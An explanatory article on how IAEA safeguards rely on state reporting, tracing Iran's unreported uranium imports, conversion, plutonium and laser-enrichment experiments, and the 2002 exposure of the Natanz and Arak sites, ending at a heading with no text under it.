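# Iran's undeclared nuclear sites and the limits of reporting by its own nuclear authority

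## How a country reports its nuclear material to inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks whether governments are keeping civil nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors start with reports in which the government lists its uranium and plutonium and the plants that hold them, and they test those reports against what they can measure. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept this arrangement by signing a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974.

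For decades Iran's reports left out imports, experiments and whole sites. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state body that ran the nuclear programme, also dealt with the International Atomic Energy Agency (the Agency). *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, dates the start of the Agency's investigation to 2002. The Agency's Board of Governors, the group of member governments that rules on compliance, found Iran in breach in September 2005 and again in June 2025. Inspectors have done almost no work in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Newer proposals for government registers of the chips and data centres behind advanced AI face the same difficulty, because such a register would hold only what somebody chose to report.

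Inspectors monitor nuclear plants because a civil industry can make both of the materials that fuel a bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by turning the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and spinning it in centrifuges. The same machines can make low enriched uranium (LEU, below 20% uranium-235) for power stations and high enriched uranium (HEU, 20% and above), which can be used in weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and it can be chemically extracted from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, so it can produce plutonium without any enrichment. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the time needed to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished bomb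 components as seven to ten days, if the workshops are ready, compared with three to twelve months for uranium below 20%.

### From the plant's ledger to Vienna

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for these agreements. Iran's agreement, the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), or INFCIRC/214, follows it closely, and most article numbers match the template's paragraph numbers. In Article 1 Iran accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, and in Article 8 it agrees to give the Agency information about that material and the plants that handle it.

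The work starts with whoever runs the plant. The operator divides it into material balance areas, zones drawn so that staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. Staff log each receipt, shipment and loss, and from time to time they stop and count what is physically there. The gap between the books and the count has its own name, material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as counted

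If an area starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships out 400 kg, its books should show 1,100 kg. If a physical count finds 1,098 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. The MUF should be zero at a reactor, where fuel arrives as assemblies that can be counted. Some gap is normal at a plant that handles gas or powder, because instruments err and material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA's benchmark for the uncertainty is 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. At 1%, a plant that processed 800 kg of plutonium would have an uncertainty of 8 kg, which the Agency treats as enough for a weapon, so even honest accounting could not by itself establish whether that much was missing.

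Article 7 obliges Iran to maintain a state system of accounting and control, and Article 32 lists what the system needs: a way to measure material, procedures for taking inventory, estimates of error, a way to evaluate unmeasured losses, and a set of records and reports. In practice, a national office collects the operators' figures, checks that operators follow the rules, sends the reports to the Agency and arranges inspectors' visits. The Agency relies heavily on this office. Article 31 commits it to "make full use" of Iran's system and to avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Agency has told member states in its annual safeguards report that the performance of these national offices significantly affects how well its own inspections work.

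The drafters recognized that an operator and its national supervisor might be too close. Under Article 81(b), the Agency considers how far a plant's operators are "functionally independent" of the accounting system when deciding how often to inspect it. The AEOI both operated plants and ran the accounting system. The remedy was modest, though, because the Agency could adjust its inspections only within limits fixed by the agreement.

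The national office sends several kinds of report. Article 62 called for an initial report on all nuclear material within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement took effect; Iran's was due by the end of June 1974. Article 63 requires an inventory change report within thirty days of the end of any month in which material arrived, left, changed hands or disappeared. Each time the operator takes a physical inventory, the office must send a material balance report within thirty days, with an inventory listing of every batch. Article 68 requires a special report "without delay" if material losses may have exceeded an agreed limit.

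Some of the entries in these reports can be used to hide missing material. The permitted reasons for a decrease in stock include measured discards (material thrown away after measurement), waste held in storage, and "other loss", which covers accidents and theft. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating discards and shipments, understating receipts and production, and letting stolen material be counted as material unaccounted for (MUF). It also includes borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

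### Two units: the significant quantity and the effective kilogram

The Agency uses two measures for amounts of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the Agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for processing losses, unlike a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. An effective kilogram is an administrative unit that determines how much paperwork and inspection a stock requires. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, that weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, and for natural uranium, by 0.0001.

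| Material | One significant quantity | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% U-235 | 25 kg of U-235 (about 28 kg of uranium) | about 1.2 kg |
| Uranium at 20% U-235 | 25 kg of U-235 (125 kg of uranium) | 25 kg |
| Uranium at 5% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 (1,500 kg of uranium) | 400 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% U-235 or less) | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

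For natural uranium, both units equal ten tonnes. Because the formula squares the enrichment level, the amount of uranium in one effective kilogram falls quickly as enrichment rises, which roughly matches the increase in danger. A tonne or two of natural uranium counts as only 0.1 to 0.2 effective kilograms, although it is plenty for testing centrifuges or practising the chemistry.

Under Article 34(c) of Iran's safeguards agreement, uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched is subject to the full reporting procedures once it enters the country, whatever the amount. Under Article 95, Iran must also notify the IAEA before a shipment arrives if it exceeds one effective kilogram, or if smaller shipments from one country total more than that within three months. So a tonne of natural uranium, which is a tenth of an effective kilogram, needs no advance notice but must still appear in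 the next inventory change report. The IAEA set out this reading in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), after Iran had read Article 95 as an exemption for small imports.

### How the Agency checks

Inspectors first compare the reports with the plant's records, which operators must keep for at least five years. Then they check the material by weighing containers, taking their own measurements, and collecting samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Together these give the Agency an unbroken record of where the material is, which it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors need this record because they cannot re-measure everything each time, and if it breaks they have to establish the inventory again.

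The agreement allows three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections serve mainly to verify the initial report and later changes to it. Routine inspections, under Article 76(c), cover only the plant's records and certain "strategic points" agreed in advance. Routine inspection of a reactor is limited to 50 inspector-days, a sixth of an inspector's working year. A plant holding no more than five effective kilograms may get one routine visit a year. The Agency gives between a day's and a week's notice, depending on the material, and may make some routine visits without notice. Special inspections can cover other information and places, but only after consultation and with the government's agreement. If the government refuses, the matter goes to the Board, which can declare access "essential and urgent".

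The IAEA can check for unreported imports without relying on the inspected country, because exporting states also report their shipments. Every quarter it sends each government a list of the transfers for which it has found a report from only one side. This works as long as the supplier reports. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are not obliged to accept full safeguards, but they have promised to notify the IAEA of nuclear material exports above one effective kilogram. One of them could therefore export up to ten tonnes of natural uranium without notifying the IAEA.

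### When a government must announce a new plant

A government must report its nuclear plants as well as its material. The Agency needs design information, which describes a plant's layout, its capacity and the route material takes through it, to decide where to put cameras and take measurements. Article 42 requires this information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility" and leaves the exact deadline to technical rules called the Subsidiary Arrangements. Code 3.1 of those rules sets the deadline and has had two versions.

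Under the original text, a government had to provide the information "normally not later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material for the first time. In 1992 the Board approved a modified text, under which a government must provide design information "as soon as the decision to construct, or to authorize construction" has been taken, and must add detail as the design develops. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) includes both versions.

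The old text allowed several more years of construction before notification than the new one. A government could build the halls and install thousands of centrifuges, and still comply if it notified the IAEA six months before the first uranium arrived. The old text applied to Iran from 1976 until 26 February 2003, when Iran accepted the new one. Whether Iran could later drop the new text on its own became the subject of a long dispute.

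### What a government need not report

Nuclear material triggers nearly every duty in the basic agreement, so much of a weapons-capable programme can fall outside it. Article 33 excludes mining and ore processing. Plants that make heavy water are not nuclear facilities under the agreement, as the IAEA acknowledged in 2003, so a government need not declare them. Nor must it declare a workshop that only makes centrifuge parts. It can also run a centrifuge empty, or with a gas that contains no uranium, without reporting it, but once it puts in uranium, even a few grams, it must report.

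A government may lawfully run a centrifuge workshop without announcing it, but it must report a test there that uses a small cylinder of UF6. An inspector cannot tell from the street whether such a test is taking place.

A government may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as naval propulsion, but Article 14 requires it to tell the Agency first and agree on arrangements.

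### Correct reports and complete reports

A report can be correct without being complete. It is correct if every entry is true, so that a cylinder, for example, is in the recorded place and has the recorded weight. It is complete if it includes everything the country should have declared. Inspectors can check correctness very well by weighing, sealing and filming, but these methods test completeness only at places the country has already declared.

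For the first twenty years inspectors concentrated on correctness. A paper the IAEA prepared for its General Conference in 1989 described the goals of inspection as mainly accountancy, which meant confirming that a facility's records were correct and doing certain checks on time. The Agency assessed each plant separately. It looked for undeclared production at plants it already knew about, research reactors in particular, but not for undeclared plants elsewhere.

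Iraq showed the weakness of relying on a country's own reports. It had a safeguards agreement like Iran's, and inspectors visited the facilities it declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a hidden nuclear programme that included material and activities Iraq had never reported. That July the Board condemned Iraq for failing to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In December Hans Blix, then the Agency's Director General, told the Board that no inspectorate could search a whole country without knowing where to look. He said that to find a concealed site, inspectors needed information from outside the government's reports, including press accounts and intelligence from other states, and would have to assess it critically.

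The Agency has the legal right to look for nuclear material that a state has not declared, although some governments have argued that it may verify only declared material unless the state has accepted some further obligation. Article 2 gives the Agency "the right and the obligation" to see that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use, and the governments that negotiated the model agreement rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material a state reported. The Board also acted on the wider reading before any new treaty existed. In September 1991 it asked for verification of both the correctness and the completeness of South Africa's inventory. Critics answer that such decisions concerned particular countries, but the agreements are the same in substance, so a right that exists under South Africa's also exists under Iran's.

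In 1993, after inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's first report, the IAEA's Board used its right to demand access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and the Board could only refer the case to the UN Security Council. According to the IAEA, the experience of these years showed that verification must also cover possible undeclared material and activities, and that some of the measures needed would require new legal authority.

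### Dust and a longer list

Two of the changes that followed matter most for Iran. The first is environmental sampling, which works because handling uranium sheds microscopic particles that settle on floors, ducts and equipment and are very hard to clean away completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a piece of cloth and seals it in a bag. A laboratory then picks out individual uranium particles and measures the proportions of their isotopes. A uranium-235 content of 0.7% suggests natural uranium, while a figure well above that suggests enrichment and gives its level. Sampling can therefore reveal an experiment that a country left out of its records. However, it gives little idea of how much material passed through, particles can arrive on second-hand equipment from another country, and inspectors need access to the building.

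The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more access and fills gaps in the list of what governments must declare. The Board approved the model text in May 1997, and each government decides whether to sign a Protocol. Once it is in force, the government must make a much wider declaration, which the IAEA describes as covering research on the fuel cycle, the buildings on nuclear sites, nuclear-related manufacturing, and exports of specified equipment and materials. The government must also declare uranium mines. The declaration therefore includes centrifuge workshops and heavy water production, which the basic agreement does not cover. The first declaration is due within 180 days, followed by annual updates and quarterly reports on exports. Inspectors can also routinely ask to visit a wider range of places, without first going through the kind of confrontation the Board had with North Korea.

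A country must have an Additional Protocol in force before the Agency will state that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The Agency calls this finding the "broader conclusion" and first reached it for a country in 1999. Even then, it offers credible assurance, not certainty, because nobody can prove that a country has no hidden sites.

Iran has applied the Protocol twice but has never been permanently bound by it. It signed on 18 December 2003 and, according to the IAEA, implemented the Protocol voluntarily from that month until February 2006. It applied the Protocol again, provisionally, from 16 January 2016 under the nuclear deal it had reached with six world powers in 2015, and stopped on 23 February 2021. The two periods total a little over seven of the more than fifty years since its safeguards agreement took effect. For the rest of that time, Iran's government had no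 duty to report a workshop making centrifuge parts.

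## What Iran left out of its reports, 1977 to 2002

Iran had been required to report refined uranium, unlike centrifuge parts, since 1974, with or without the Additional Protocol. On 16 September 2002 Reza Aghazadeh, the head of the AEOI, told the Agency's member states that Iran "has submitted all its nuclear activities" to the Agency's supervision. His speech is the first item in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005), a collection of papers for the British Parliament. When Aghazadeh spoke, Iran had never reported two of its uranium imports, and it had written off as lost part of an older stock that its chemists had used.

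Fourteen months later, the IAEA sent its Board a report that traced four imports from their arrival in Iran. The uranium weights below are calculated from the chemical formulas.

| Year | Imported material | Uranium content | When Iran reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 20 kg of U3O8 and 50 kg of UO2, both depleted | about 61 kg | By 1978, when the Agency exempted it from safeguards |
| 1982 | 531 tonnes of U3O8 concentrate, natural | about 450 tonnes | 1990 |
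| 1991 | 1,005 kg of UF6, 402 kg of UF4 and 401.5 kg of UO2, all natural | about 1,340 kg | 2003 |
| 1993 | 50 kg of metal, natural | 50 kg | 2003 |

U3O8 is the oxide in ore concentrate, the powder that uranium mills sell. UO2, uranium dioxide, goes into reactor fuel. UF4, uranium tetrafluoride, is an intermediate compound from which a plant can make either UF6 gas or uranium metal. Engineers call these chemical steps conversion. Depleted uranium is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

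The 1982 shipment is by far the largest, and Iran reported it eight years late. The Agency did not count that delay among the Iranian breaches it listed in 2003 and 2004, which involved much smaller amounts.

### Twenty years off the books

The safeguards agreement lets a government ask the Agency to exempt small stocks. In 1978 Iran requested an exemption for its 70 kg of depleted material. The Agency agreed, and the stock was absent from the accounts for twenty years.

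Iranian technicians used it during those years at the nuclear technology centre in Isfahan. In 1981 Iran commissioned a foreign supplier to build a uranium chemistry laboratory there, and in 1984 a second laboratory for making fuel pellets. In the chemistry laboratory, the technicians also processed 85 kg of the natural concentrate from 1982. Iran mentioned the two laboratories to a senior Agency official who visited in 1993, but did not formally report them or the work done in them until 1998.

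The exemption ended that year, after what the IAEA called "lengthy discussions". The material returned to the accounts, and Iran had to explain every missing kilogram. Iran recorded the missing material as process loss, meaning it was lost during the work. For each stock, the recorded loss was at least a quarter of what the laboratories had handled.

Declaring material lost makes the accounts balance. The fuel laboratory had started with 50 kg of UO2 and Iran declared 13.1 kg of it lost, so the accounts expected 36.9 kg. If a count finds that amount, no material is unaccounted for and the arithmetic gives no reason for suspicion. The losses were not obviously implausible either, because small-scale chemistry produces failed batches and residues that nobody bothers to recover, and no industrial benchmark applies to it. However, Iran declared in 1998 that the chemistry laboratory had been closed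 since 1987, although the experiments it reported there ran until 1993.

### The 1991 import and the effective kilogram

The UF6, UF4 and UO2 that arrived in 1991 went to the AEOI's research centre in Tehran. Neither Iran nor the exporter reported them. The Agency's reports do not name the supplying country, but according to a November 2003 Los Angeles Times story, *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, the chemicals came from China. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China had promised to notify the Agency of exports above a certain size, and this shipment was well below it.

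Neither side reported the sale, so the Agency's quarterly comparison of transfers showed no discrepancy. The Agency recorded in June 2003 that it had needed to ask the supplier repeatedly before the supplier confirmed the sale. Iran acknowledged the import when the Director General visited in February 2003.

In a letter of 26 February it argued that it had broken no rule. Articles 34(c) and 95 of its agreement, as Iran read them, required no report of an import that came to less than one effective kilogram. The calculation takes the uranium in each compound and multiplies the total by the factor for natural uranium, 0.0001:

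(1,005 × 0.676) + (402 × 0.758) + (401.5 × 0.881) ≈ 679 + 305 + 354 ≈ 1,340 kg of uranium

1,340 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.13 effective kilogram

Iran's figure for the quantity was correct, but the Agency replied that Iran had misread the law, because the threshold in Article 95 applies only to advance notice and Article 34(c) contains no minimum. On Iran's reading, a country could import almost ten tonnes of natural uranium, nearly a full significant quantity, without ever reporting it.

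Iran's own conduct also counts against the argument. In 1978 it sought an exemption for depleted uranium that came to less than a hundredth of an effective kilogram. If imports that small had not been reportable, Iran would have had no reason to ask. Iran did not make the argument to the Agency in 1991, and did so only after the supplier had confirmed the sale.

Iran filed the missing inventory change report on 15 April 2003, about twelve years late. By then its chemists had used much of the material at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, an undeclared part of the Tehran centre. They turned 376.6 kg of the UF4 into uranium metal in 113 experiments, which Iran dated to 1995–2000. They used 44 kg of the UO2 to test purification equipment and make pellets, and some of the resulting waste went to a disposal site near Qom, where inspectors could not measure it. The UF6 stayed in its cylinders, except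 for a missing 1.9 kg that became part of the investigation of the Kalaye Electric workshop.

All this took place at the same centre as the Tehran Research Reactor, which inspectors knew well and which was under safeguards throughout.

### A sample that did not match

Iran had tested the easier steps of conversion extensively, but between February and July 2003 it told the Agency several times that it had never tested the harder ones, from UO2 to UF4 and from UF4 to UF6, even on a laboratory scale. The Agency's experts doubted this because Iran was building a large conversion plant at Isfahan, and engineers normally test each process on a small scale before designing a commercial plant around it.

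Inspectors took waste samples at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories to check Iran's account of the 1991 material. The results came back in July 2003 and showed depleted UF4 mixed with natural UF4. All the imported UF4 was natural, and Iran's declared inventory contained no depleted UF4.

The AEOI replied on 19 August that "intensive investigations" had turned up some laboratory experiments from around 1990, as the IAEA reported that month. Chemists in Tehran had made UF4 from the depleted UO2 imported in 1977, which was part of the 13.1 kg that Iran had written off at the fuel laboratory in 1998. On 9 October Iran acknowledged that between 1981 and 1993 it had made practically all the important conversion materials, in kilogram quantities, without reporting any of it.

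Sampling worked here because the isotopes in the waste could not have come from the stock Iran said it had used. It can also raise false alarms. Inspectors found depleted uranium in shielded cells at the Tehran reactor, and Iran suggested it had come from imported shielding containers. The Agency compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers and accepted that this explanation was possible.

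With Iran's letters of October 2003 the Agency could match part of the 1998 losses to real uses.

| Stock processed | Declared lost in 1998 | Loss rate | Later traced to unreported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg of depleted U3O8 | 5.2 kg | 26% | none |
| 50 kg of depleted UO2 | 13.1 kg | 26% | 8.1 kg |
| 85 kg of natural U3O8 | 45 kg | 53% | about 12.7 kg |

Of the 8.1 kg of depleted UO2, Iran used 1.2 kg to make UF4 and put 6.9 kg into a reactor. The 12.7 kg of natural concentrate is the amount needed to make the 12.2 kg of UO2 that Iran said it had produced from "lost" material between 1982 and 1987, which it later turned into UF4. Altogether, about 21 kg of the 63 kg written off, or one third, had gone into experiments. The rest may have been a true loss, but the Agency's reports do not settle this.

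### Plutonium from uranium that Iran had written off

Between 1988 and 1992 technicians at Isfahan pressed 6.9 kg of UO2 into pellets, and the Tehran Research Reactor irradiated them, which turned a very small part of the uranium into plutonium. Technicians at the Tehran centre then dissolved about 3 kg of the pellets and separated the plutonium in three shielded glove boxes. Iran put the other 4 kg in containers and buried them in the grounds of the centre, where they still were when it recorded the 6.9 kg as a process loss in 1998.

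Iran said it had irradiated the pellets as part of a project to make isotopes such as iodine and molybdenum, and had separated the plutonium to learn the chemistry of reprocessing. It had reported neither the work nor the plutonium. In November 2003 it showed inspectors the plutonium in two small bottles, one of which had leaked completely.

Iran's corrected declaration of its plutonium was also wrong. It put the amount at about 200 micrograms, but the IAEA calculated in February 2004 that 3 kg of targets should have produced substantially more. In May Iran conceded that its estimate of how much the targets had produced was too low and accepted the Agency's figure of about 100 milligrams, but maintained that it had extracted only 200 micrograms. Even 100 milligrams is only 1/80,000 of the 8 kg in a significant quantity of plutonium. The dates were still in dispute that November. Iran said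 that it had stopped in 1993, while the Agency's measurements suggested that the plutonium might have been separated later.

During the same investigation, in September 2003, inspectors reading the reactor's operating records noticed that Iran had irradiated bismuth samples between 1989 and 1993. Iran had no duty to declare the experiment because bismuth is not nuclear material. Irradiating bismuth produces polonium-210, which has a few civilian uses and can also help start the chain reaction in some weapon designs. Iran said the work was a study of nuclear batteries, but the IAEA remained "somewhat uncertain" about that explanation in November 2004.

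### A false loss among the corrections

Iran made another false entry in 2003, in the overdue reports meant to correct its accounts of the 1991 import. It declared about 9.4 kg of the 402 kg of UF4 as process loss. In October it acknowledged that chemists in Tehran had used 9.43 kg of UF4 to make UF6, a step it had denied ever testing. It showed inspectors the dismantled equipment and cylinders holding about 6.5 kg of UF6, in a container at another AEOI centre in Karaj, west of Tehran.

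The 9.43 kg of UF4 contained about 7.1 kg of uranium, and the 6.5 kg of UF6 contained about 4.4 kg. About 2.7 kg of uranium therefore did not end up in the product, and part of that was probably a true loss. Iran had declared more than was really lost, but only someone who knew about the cylinders could have detected this.

### The conversion plant at Isfahan

Iran declared the Isfahan conversion plant well before 2003. It had negotiated with a foreign supplier from 1991 to have the plant built, lost the contract in 1997, kept the drawings and began construction itself in 1999. It sent the Agency preliminary design information on 31 July 2000. This was earlier than required, because the old 180-day rule still applied to Iran and it did not expect to start the first production line until November 2003. Inspectors visited regularly from 2000 to compare the building with the design.

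Their difficulty was that the plant was meant to turn ore concentrate into 200 tonnes of UF6 a year, and UF6 has little use except as feed for enrichment. Iran said in 2000 that the enrichment would take place abroad. The enriched gas would then return to Isfahan, where the plant would turn most of it into fuel oxide at 5% uranium-235 and a little into metal at 19.7%, just below the threshold for HEU.

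In July 2000 Iran declared that it would send uranium gas abroad for enrichment, although it already had a centrifuge programme, which it later dated to 1985. It began building enrichment halls at Natanz in 2001 and dropped the account of enrichment abroad in February 2003, when it declared the site. Enrichment abroad may still have been a real option in July 2000, because Iran has dated its decision to build at Natanz only to some point between 1997 and 2002. But anyone who relied on the declaration would have concluded that Iran had no enrichment work of its own.

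During a visit in 2002, inspectors noticed that Iran had converted a production line for depleted uranium metal into one for natural uranium metal. They asked for new design information, which Iran provided in April 2003. None of Iran's existing or planned reactors needed metal fuel to produce power. In July, Iran said that in the early 1990s it had not known which type of reactor it would build, and that the metal was also useful for radiation shielding. In October, it added that it had wanted the metal for enriching uranium with lasers.

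The unreported experiments contributed to the declared plant at Isfahan. In 2004 IAEA experts compared the supplier's documents with the equipment there. The agency reported in June that the two matched except in the purification of concentrate and the production of metal, for which Iran had used methods it developed at the Tehran centre.

### The laser work

Between 1975 and 1998, Iran signed contracts with four foreign suppliers for laser enrichment technology, which can separate uranium-235 without centrifuges. Under one of these contracts, signed in 1991, it received 50 kg of natural uranium metal in 1993. Iran reported neither the metal nor its laser laboratories. It allotted 8 kg to experiments at the Tehran centre and 22 kg to a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, outside the capital, which ran for a few weeks around the end of 2002.

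Iran dismantled the pilot plant in May 2003 and let inspectors in that August. Officials then described it as a former laboratory for fusion research and spectroscopy. On 21 October Iran acknowledged the enrichment work, but said its system could reach 3% uranium-235 or slightly more. Laboratory reports it handed over in May 2004 showed averages of 8% to 9%, with some samples at about 15%.

These were milligram amounts, and the Agency concluded that Iran's description of them fitted the evidence. Its experts also judged that the equipment ordered for Lashkar Ab'ad could have made HEU if the supplier had delivered all of it. The supplier had failed to get export licences for some of the parts.

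### What inspectors could still measure

Few records survived and much of the waste was out of reach, and in November 2004 the IAEA concluded that "a precise nuclear material accounting is not possible". In October 2003 Iran had presented 17 kg of uranium in assorted compounds gathered from all over the Tehran centre, with little information about where some of it had come from. In January 2004 inspectors watched staff at Karaj recover another 1.25 kg from the old conversion equipment. The equipment was large enough to have handled more uranium than Iran declared, and in February the IAEA would not rule that out. Its inspectors later found the equipment in very good condition and apparently little used, which supported Iran's figures. Staff destroyed it during the recovery work, at Iran's initiative.

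The Agency told its Board in November 2003 that the hidden work involved small quantities of nuclear material but included enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. It had found no evidence by then that the work belonged to a weapons programme. By November 2004 Iran had filed inventory change reports for all the activities the Agency had listed. The Agency could account for all of Iran's declared material, but it could not yet say that Iran had declared everything.

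## Natanz and Arak become public, 2002 to early 2003

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group, told reporters in Washington that the AEOI was secretly building nuclear plants near Natanz and Arak, in central Iran. The NCRI is the political arm of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, a movement that wants to overthrow Iran's clerical government. Questions about the two sites later exposed the hidden laboratory work.

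### What the exiles got right and wrong

In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), Jafarzadeh, the group's US representative, placed the Natanz site on the old road from Kashan, about 40 kilometres south-east of the city, and said the AEOI was passing it off as a project to fight the desert. He said two contractors had started the buildings two years earlier and would finish them in three months. He also named a front company, Kala-Electric, and gave its street address in Tehran. This was Kalaye Electric, and inspectors would later ask to see its workshop. He said the Arak project was a heavy water plant on a river bank at Khondab, which the AEOI ran through another front, the Mesbah Energy Company.

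The Agency later confirmed both sites and the link to Kalaye Electric. But Jafarzadeh never mentioned enrichment or centrifuges at Natanz. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group had called the site a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. A fuel plant turns uranium into pellets and rods for a reactor, and it cannot produce material for a bomb. The exiles had therefore described Natanz as much less dangerous than it was, even as they accused Iran of working on nuclear weapons.

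Satellite images of the sites became public four months later. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, used the exiles' rough directions to search a commercial satellite company's archive. According to the institute's own account, republished by Iran Watch, it found a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002, the day Aghazadeh gave his assurance to the Agency's member states.

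CNN (2002) broadcast the images in December. In its accompanying assessment, the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) judged that Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel plant and was possibly an enrichment plant, most likely one using centrifuges. The plant did not appear to be running. Analysts identified the Arak plant from its appearance, since heavy water plants look much alike. The images of Natanz did not prove on their own that the buildings were for centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association noted that the institute also relied on "other sources", which it did not name.

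The institute also inferred from the heavy water production plant at Arak that Iran might be planning a heavy water reactor, although its analysts could not find one. No reactor in Iran used enough heavy water to justify such a plant, and the power reactor under construction at Bushehr used none.

### Who knew first

President George W. Bush said in March 2005 that a dissident group had revealed the sites to the world. In *Exiles and Iran Intel*, the arms control analyst Paul Kerr quoted the remark and contrasted it with statements by US officials that they already knew about the sites. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, argued in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that US intelligence had found Natanz and that the group had passed on second-hand information.

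His main evidence is an article by Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter Nuclear Fuel, dated 23 December 2002. Western officials told Hibbs that US analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak for about a year, from reconnaissance images and records of Iranian purchases. About six months before the article, the United States had given the Agency the precise coordinates. Agency staff in Vienna then studied commercial satellite photographs of both places.

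Six months before the article was late June, some seven weeks before the press conference. That margin is thin when the interval is only "about" six months, but Lewis adds that Mohamed ElBaradei, the Agency's Director General, confirmed the interval to the Associated Press that December. Lewis also noted, and repeated in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), that the exiles were wrong about the plant's purpose. US analysts identified it correctly, and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security was the first person to identify Natanz publicly as a centrifuge plant, on CNN.

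The later official statements are weaker evidence than Hibbs's article. In February 2004 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said it was "flat wrong" that the exiles' reports had surprised his agency. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq* reported that he was answering David Kay, the former head of the CIA's search for weapons in Iraq. Tenet also had reason to defend his agency. Hibbs's article appeared more than a year before that dispute, but Hibbs's sources were also officials, and no government has published the documents that would settle the dates.

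It is even less certain how the exiles got their information. They credited their own research and a network inside Iran. Jafarzadeh described a dispute between the AEOI and the governor's office in Kashan, and said a deputy governor general was turned away at the gate. These details sound like local knowledge, but an intelligence service could also have supplied them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* called it "widely believed" that the evidence came from Israel. In 2025, ProPublica published an article based on interviews with ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials. According to a summary in the news digest Daily Alert, Mossad discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which went public two years later.

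The group's next leads were not all as good. According to Kerr, the exiles had named the Kolahdouz industrial complex in western Tehran as a secret nuclear site. Inspectors visited three places there in October 2003, saw no enrichment work, and found no sign of nuclear material in their samples.

Whichever account is right, the Agency did not learn of Natanz from Iran. Agency inspectors worked in the country throughout the construction, and the AEOI, which answered their questions, was in charge of the site.

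### The visit of February 2003

In September 2002, during the Agency's General Conference in Vienna, ElBaradei asked Aghazadeh to confirm whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. In its June 2003 report, the IAEA attributed the question to media reports in August 2002 and did not mention any briefing from the United States. If Hibbs was right, the press conference probably gave ElBaradei a source he could cite openly.

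Aghazadeh told him some of Iran's plans to produce its own fuel and agreed to a visit in October. The visit was postponed to December, and Iran asked for another delay shortly before the satellite images came out. The US State Department had refused to discuss the exiles' claims in August because they touched on intelligence, but its spokesman, Richard Boucher, now said that Iran had been "caught constructing a secret underground site", in remarks collected by the Acronym Institute.

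On 9 February 2003, President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the Natanz plant, uranium mines and conversion plants in a televised speech, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. ElBaradei arrived in Iran on 21 February with the Agency's head of safeguards.

Iran showed visiting IAEA officials two enrichment plants at Natanz. The smaller, a nearly complete pilot plant, was designed for about 1,000 centrifuges. Workers had already installed more than 100 casings, the outer cylinders in which the rotors spin, and Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said the remaining centrifuges would be installed by the end of 2003. The larger was a commercial plant planned for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran expected to begin installing them in early 2005, after tests in the pilot plant had confirmed the design. Iran also confirmed that the plant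 under construction at Arak would make heavy water.

Iranian officials told the visitors that they had developed the centrifuges through modelling and simulation, without ever putting uranium into one. The Agency's staff doubted this. The claim mattered because Iran had to report any test with uranium gas, and in October 2003 it admitted that it had carried out such tests.

Inspectors visited Natanz three times between March and early June. They took baseline samples at the pilot plant before any uranium arrived. Those samples contained the particles of high enriched uranium (HEU) that later became the main issue in the investigation of Kalaye Electric.

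### Did building Natanz break the agreement?

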